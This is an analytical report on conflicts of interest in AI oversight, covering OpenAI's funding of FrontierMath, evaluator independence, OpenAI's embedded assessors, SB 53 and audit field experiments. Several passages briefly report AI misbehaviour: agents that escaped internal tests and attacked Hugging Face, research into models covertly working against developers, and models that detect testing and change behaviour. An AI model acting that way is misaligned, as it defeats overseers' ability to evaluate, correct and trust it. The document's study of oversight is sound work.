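Most people who check AI companies need something from those companies, such as access to an unreleased model, a research grant or help with an election, whereas the officials who blocked the .org and Hershey sales did not depend on the buyers or sellers.

Suppose an evaluator charges a laboratory $1 million to test each new model and expects to test 20 of them. If a harsh report on the first model would make the laboratory hire someone else, honesty could cost the evaluator $19 million in later fees. Even when it pays nothing, a laboratory can choose an evaluator known for mild reports or withhold its worst results. An evaluator who hopes to work at the laboratory, perhaps for several times her present salary, also has a reason not to annoy it.

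Auditors of company accounts have the same problem, and American law has tried to limit it since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. At a listed company, independent directors rather than managers choose the auditor and set its fee. The auditor may not also keep the company's books, and its lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone from the audit team takes a top financial job at the company, a one-year cooling-off period normally stops the audit firm from auditing that company. The company still pays for the audit, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this matters.

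### How OpenAI paid for a test of its own model

In November 2024, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, or standard set of questions for comparing AI models. Epoch used new, unpublished problems so that no model could have learned the answers in training. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Until that day, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

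Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch withheld those 50 so that it could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. It could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November and got permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. It then disclosed the funding, but it didn't disclose OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to the solutions until the following month, after one of Epoch's contractors complained online.

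More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. They did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that most of them had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers private. Epoch admits that the agreement let it tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so it can't put all the blame on the contract.

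There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally promised not to, but outsiders can't check such a promise. A developer could also benefit without training on the solutions, for example by using them to choose the best of several versions of a model. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't prove misuse. But a customer who relied on OpenAI's figure would have expected a much better model than the one on sale.

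The 50 problems that Epoch held back are a useful check, but not a very sensitive one. A model that solves 25% of the other 250 should solve 12 or 13 of the 50, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 18. A model whose real ability was 10% would solve only about five, so the check would probably expose it, but could miss a smaller advantage.

Epoch apologised and promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both for each benchmark. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned a set of harder problems.

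### What independent evaluators live on

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has a stricter rule. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says that METR has never accepted payment from a frontier laboratory for running evaluations (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). METR also refuses donations from these companies' employees or made at their direction. The rule protects METR from the $19 million problem, but it is expensive because METR competes with the laboratories for staff. METR still isn't fully independent of the laboratories, which give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for.

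Few early evaluators had much independence. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said nobody should call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Evaluators that refuse the laboratories' money usually depend on a few rich donors instead. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn provides much of the money for another of Epoch's donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either has tried to influence Epoch, but anyone reading its comparisons of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would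 want to know about these investments.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard does not require evaluators to say who pays them and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its employment rule does not cover people who recently left a laboratory, used to consult for one or are considering a job offer from one. Evaluators must disclose when a competitor of the tested company owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. It also can't remove evaluators' fear that an unfavourable report will end their access.

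Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured. His examples show how an evaluator with a conflict of interest could comply with AEF-1, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Some of the gaps would be hard to close without excluding most of the people who understand frontier models, because many of them learned their skills at an AI lab. Recent employment and job offers are easier to deal with, since evaluators could easily disclose them.

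### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' own announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

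| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
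| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each team member and can reject someone over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. Transluce's staff can study at least one internal model, read the models' reasoning and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

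Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that monitoring software was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

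Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from internal tests. But Transluce will give its full report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and can take disputes to the committee without first raising them with OpenAI's executives. This gives the SSC, which seems to have no full-time staff, a source of information that OpenAI's managers don't control.

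OpenAI's protocol also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Goodfire shows why they matter. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If OpenAI might make another offer, Goodfire's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. One of those owners is Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire in 2025 and might benefit if OpenAI looked bad. These interests could bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but one wouldn't necessarily offset the other. thezvi thinks Goodfire's task looks more like contract work than an assessment, though he considers all four organisations good choices.

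The main criticism is that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with anyone not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

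Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It also describes the limits of the earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, in which three researchers had six days on site and so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than their own.

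OpenAI replies that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet and that it expects to deepen them. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some secrets, but these are better reasons for careful vetting and secure rooms than for a list of approved colleagues. None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although an outsider with real access could check this without publishing any technical secrets.

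Anthropic made the broader promise first, and METR has already published some uncomfortable findings about the company. NPR reports that METR's November 2026 report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. But at both companies, access depends on a voluntary promise, so managers can end an assessor's work by not inviting it back. The assessor can protest publicly but has no right to return. OpenAI could largely solve this by letting the SSC choose the assessors for fixed terms, much as independent directors choose a listed company's auditor.

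### Which rules require an independent auditor?

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that chose a friendly auditor might face criticism but not a penalty.

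California's SB 53, which has bound the largest developers since January 2026, requires a company releasing a new frontier model to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The company doesn't have to use any, and the law doesn't define independence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, promise to let independent outsiders test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is optional, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

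Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed regulating AI auditors. AB 1405 originally required them to register with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints. SB 813 originally let the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, after considering each body's independence from the industry. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits.

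Registration would make it easier to identify auditors who have worked for the same laboratory for years. Licensing is riskier if developers can choose which licensed body audits them, because the bodies might compete for customers by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage investments they sold. An attorney general who can withdraw a licence provides some protection, but only if they discover the leniency.

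### Does funding change what researchers conclude?

The best evidence on industry funding comes from outside AI. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference. A larger review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017 found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them.

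These associations don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may fund people who already agree with it, or pay for studies only when it expects a favourable result. Documents or contract terms can provide stronger evidence, for example if they show that a sponsor stopped a researcher from publishing.

Choosing whom to fund can still distort a debate. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers think a technology is safe, 80 think it is dangerous, and each writes one paper a year. If a company funds the 20 optimists to write four papers a year each, the new papers will be evenly divided, even though nobody has changed their view or written anything dishonest.

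There is much less evidence about AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's support for universities, but it doesn't test whether funded researchers reach different conclusions from unfunded ones. AI companies also control the models and computing power that many researchers need, so a study of grants alone would underestimate their influence.

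Most of the evidence about policy institutes comes from individual disputes. In 2017 the Washington think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn and his team, who had praised a large EU fine against Google. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt had given New America more than $21 million. Lynn blamed pressure from Google. Google denied any role, and New America said the problem was how Lynn treated colleagues. Even if New America is right, researchers at other institutes funded by Google may have become more careful about criticising the company.

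### Money in the 2026 elections

American law lets a person give only a few thousand dollars per election directly to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC, a political group that spends independently of the candidates, can accept any amount. Companies with federal contracts may not give to super PACs, but their executives may.

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Federal Election Commission records show that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, gave it a total of $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. In late October Reuters reported that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress. For example, it supported Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who wants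 a federal law to stop states from regulating AI.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money as individuals. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI means "being thoughtful", not opposing regulation, and Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. The couple later backed out of a promise to give another $25 million, according to The New York Times. Brockman was also one of the executives who signed the White House accord. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accuses some industry leaders of claiming to support regulation while funding a campaign against the politicians who support it.

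Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state laws. When it announced the first $20 million in February 2026, Anthropic said that companies building AI have a responsibility to make sure it serves the public and not only themselves. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Both sides could sincerely believe in a policy that also makes them richer, and outsiders can't tell from the size of a donation whether the donor is sincere.

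It is also hard to prove that such spending decides elections, partly because groups often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. In 2024 Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. She came third, but she might well have lost without that spending. Other members of Congress could still conclude that opposing the industry was risky. This resembles Lessig's dependence corruption, because a politician may avoid a subject without taking the industry's money.

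Leading the Future, a super PAC, has to disclose its donors to the FEC, but nonprofits linked to super PACs generally don't. One such nonprofit, Build American AI, has run advertisements asking Congress for a national AI standard. If someone gave it $10 million for advertisements about AI policy that mentioned no candidate, the FEC's records would show neither the gift nor the advertisements. If the nonprofit instead passed the money to a super PAC, the records would list the nonprofit but usually not the original donor.

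The same disclosure gap exists on the other side. Reuters calls Public First Action a political action committee, but Anthropic described it as a nonprofit when announcing its gift to the group. The public knows about the gift largely because Anthropic disclosed it, and another company could have given as much in secret.

Even donations to super PACs can stay hidden until after an election. The last regular reports before the vote on 3 November covered donations up to 14 October, and the next were not due until 3 December. A donor who gave $10 million on 15 October could therefore pay for almost three weeks of advertisements before voters could learn who had paid for them.

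## Do disclosure and audits reduce corruption?

Disclosure and audits reduce corruption only if somebody can act on what they reveal. For example, if a voter doesn't find out who paid for an October advertisement until December, after the election, she can't change her vote.

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that the right combination of monitoring and punishment can control corruption. In the simplest version of their reasoning, a corrupt act doesn't pay if

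p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

Suppose an executive can make $1 million by steering a laboratory's contract to a firm he secretly part-owns, but would lose $4 million in repayments and forfeited shares if caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $400,000 and the deal is worth the risk. If a new rule making the laboratory publish who owns its suppliers raises that chance to 50%, the expected penalty is $2 million and the deal is no longer worth it.

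This assumes that a penalty follows detection. If the executive controls the board and no outsider can sue, F is zero, and he can go ahead with the deal even if it will become public. If only one in ten exposed executives pays the penalty, the expected penalty is $400,000 even when detection is certain, the same as before the new rule.

The penalty can come from bad publicity instead of a court. OpenAI gave up its power to cancel former employees' equity within days of press reports about it. But embarrassment is an unreliable penalty, because a scandal may do an executive little harm while his company keeps growing. The condition also describes someone who weighs the odds of getting caught, so it explains little about dependence corruption, in which nobody breaks a rule.

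### Indonesia: auditors or neighbours?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, which in late 2003 were about to surface dirt roads with government grants of roughly $8,800 each. Olken told 283 of them, in subdistricts chosen at random, that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%, and would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

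To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained, and compared the cost of those materials with the village's accounts. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft, for example when sand blows off a truck.

About 28% of the road money was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with about 19% in villages with one. Estimates of the reduction range from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about 8, or roughly 30% of the original level. Villages that auditors had not yet visited improved as much as villages they had visited, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

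Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. In some villages his team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing did not fall measurably. Villagers who attended protected their own wages but did much less about missing materials, which made up three quarters of the spending and whose loss hurt each villager only a little. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which stopped village leaders from giving them mainly to their supporters.

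Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, which rarely proves theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that an audit cut the missing share to about 6%. Officials' relatives also got more of the jobs on audited projects, which suggests that some officials switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't check.

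Olken judged the audits worth their cost. His results also fit the experience of the cooperatives, where most members had a vote but little reason to spend time checking the accounts.

### Brazil: what remains after the auditors leave

Olken's villages were expecting an audit, whereas Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied in a 2018 paper whether an audit still has an effect years later. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has held public lotteries to choose which smaller municipalities to audit. By early 2015 it had audited more than 1,900, some of them more than once. The three economists compared municipalities that had already been audited with others facing their first audit. Because a lottery had chosen which municipalities were audited earlier, they could attribute the difference between the two groups to the earlier audit.

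An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Both are relative changes, so the 8% should be compared with Olken's 30%, not his eight percentage points. A smaller effect is plausible because a mayor whose town had just been audited knew that another audit soon was unlikely.

In the economists' model, most of the improvement comes from mayors' fear of prosecution and other non-electoral penalties. In Java, much of the threat seems to have come from voters. The studies differ on who punishes best, but in both, audits worked better where somebody could impose a penalty.

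### Gujarat: who pays the auditor?

The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the government, but in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors sent their reports to the state regulator, which could shut a factory down.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

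The regulator assigned auditors to about half the plants, chosen at random, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

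The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It is still strong evidence against letting the audited party choose and pay its own auditor, because many of the same audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one.

More inspections don't always help much. In a related experiment, the same four economists had the regulator double its inspections of some plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They think the extra visits did little because they were random, whereas the regulator's own inspectors already knew where to find the worst polluters.

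### When admitting a conflict makes advice worse

An audit gives information to someone who can punish wrongdoing. When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, however, the listener usually has to work out alone how much to discount the advice.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well disclosure works in a 2005 study with jars of coins. Students guessed the value of each jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they were paid more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they were paid more for high ones. When they also had to tell the guesser about the incentive for high guesses, they suggested about $24. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and earned less than guessers who weren't told.

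Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. In either case, a director who discloses that she owns shares in a supplier and then recommends it could do more harm than if she had recommended it without disclosing the shares.

Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a more encouraging result in 2014, when they let advisers decline the conflict of interest. In three experiments with real money, a disclosure rule led more advisers to avoid the conflict so that they could say they had none. The stakes in all these experiments were small, and nobody's career depended on the outcome, but the results suggest that disclosure is more likely to reduce conflicts that people can avoid. A director can sell her shares in a supplier, and an evaluator can refuse a laboratory's fee,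 as METR does. A laboratory can't easily refuse computing from the few companies able to provide it, so disclosing that dependence is unlikely to end it.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of openness in the industry, but it covers a different kind of information. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about the data and computing that go into a company's main model, the model's abilities and risks, and what happens once people use it.

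The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 drop looks worse than it was, partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the drop.

Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed how much computing and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 points to 31, OpenAI's from 49 to 35 and Anthropic's from 51 to 46. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the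 Decline* concludes from such differences that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities.

A company could score 100 on this index and still hide who controls it. The closest indicators cover an organisation chart, a whistleblower policy, commitments to governments, and whether some body reviews a model before release. None covers who owns the company, who appoints its directors, which insiders hold stakes in its suppliers, or how the board voted. OpenAI would have lost no points for its chief executive's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

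The index discloses its own conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the index, the scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

### How graders rate the safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, bear more directly on control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic also got the best overall grade, a C+, when the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025.

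The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each point would have scored 75%, by far the highest such figure for any part of the assessment, so it is hard to blame the weak scores on immature science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

Many frameworks also use loose wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for situations where the company might have to pause development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Some companies weakened their promises between versions without explaining why.

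These grades measure what companies promise in their documents, and a company might behave better or worse than it promises. The grades also involve judgement, and they predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

### What SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53 made part of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft, responds to serious incidents and makes sure its staff follow it. The company must review the framework every year. It must also publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days, which should make it harder to weaken the framework quietly.

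The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and the results, with each new frontier model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The Act does not require it to disclose who its owners are, its directors' conflicts of interest or how the board votes.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. In 2025 Anthropic took in $1 million about every two hours. If breaching its framework let a company release a model early and earn $2 billion, the fine alone would fall far short of the deterrence condition. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the deterrent. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for makers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever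 is higher. For Anthropic in 2025, 3% would have been about $138 million.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds them to frameworks they write themselves. A commitment to pause at a certain threshold is much easier to violate than a statement that the company may consider a pause.

### Trade secrets, security and box-ticking

Companies object that disclosure helps competitors, and they have a point about training methods, which rivals could copy. IBM and the American developer Writer revealed what their models cost to build, but both put the figure at $10 million or less. A laboratory spending billions has more to lose, and the developers of the most expensive models reveal the least about computing. The objection is much weaker for ownership and conflicts of interest, because a competitor gains very little from learning that a director owns part of a chip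 supplier and left the room for the vote.

The security objection is also partly right, since describing a laboratory's defences might help a thief. But eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Anthropic and Google, gave enough detail about how they prevent model theft to earn the point for that indicator. Wan and colleagues note that these two had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

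Box-ticking is harder to avoid. Earlier editions of the index gave companies credit for empty statements, such as that a language model can generate text. In 2025, companies gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding to their answers after they saw their first scores. Those changes may provide useful new information, but they also let a company with a diligent compliance department look more open than one without.

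In Java, the auditors' complaints about missing receipts and ledgers rarely proved anything, but villages with better records had less money missing. A badly kept register of conflicts of interest might similarly help an auditor decide where to look first.

One reply to the first two objections is to disclose sensitive details confidentially to a regulator. SB 53 partly works this way. A company can black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The public has no right to see those summaries. In Europe, companies that follow the EU's code of practice give their frameworks to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full.

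The Gujarat experiment suggests that private reports can change behaviour if they are honest and the recipient can punish wrongdoing. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator found no problems or failed to act. A regulator could partly address this by publishing which companies it had examined, when, and whether it had required any changes, without revealing technical details. Governments also change their minds, as FinCEN did when it decided to delete the information it had collected about American owners.

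### From roads and factories to AI laboratories

The field studies apply best to ordinary self-dealing. An auditor can compare what a laboratory paid an insider's firm with the market price, much as Olken's engineers compared a village's accounts with the gravel in its road. The Gujarat result should also apply, because it concerns the auditor's incentives and depends little on what the auditor measures.

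The comparison is much weaker for decisions about safety. An auditor can dig a hole to check the gravel, but has no similar way to check whether three weeks of testing were enough. Rost argues that disclosure works well on simple systems that a company keeps secret, but becomes ineffective when the system can outwit its overseers. Some recent models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even an honest, well-paid auditor with full access might reach the wrong conclusion about them.

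The sums at stake in AI organisations are also far larger. A member of a Javanese road committee received about $17 a month, so having to return stolen money in front of the neighbours was a serious threat. An executive with billions in shares may barely notice a penalty that would ruin a village official. None of the three field studies tested whether audits reduce legal influence, such as the power a cloud company has over a laboratory that needs its chips.

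Nobody can repeat Olken's experiment across AI companies, because there are only a handful of large ones and any difference between them could have many causes. But a regulator could randomise within each company. It might announce that it will examine a tenth of supplier contracts and safety tests in depth, choose which ones by lottery after staff finish the work, and publish how many problems it finds each year.
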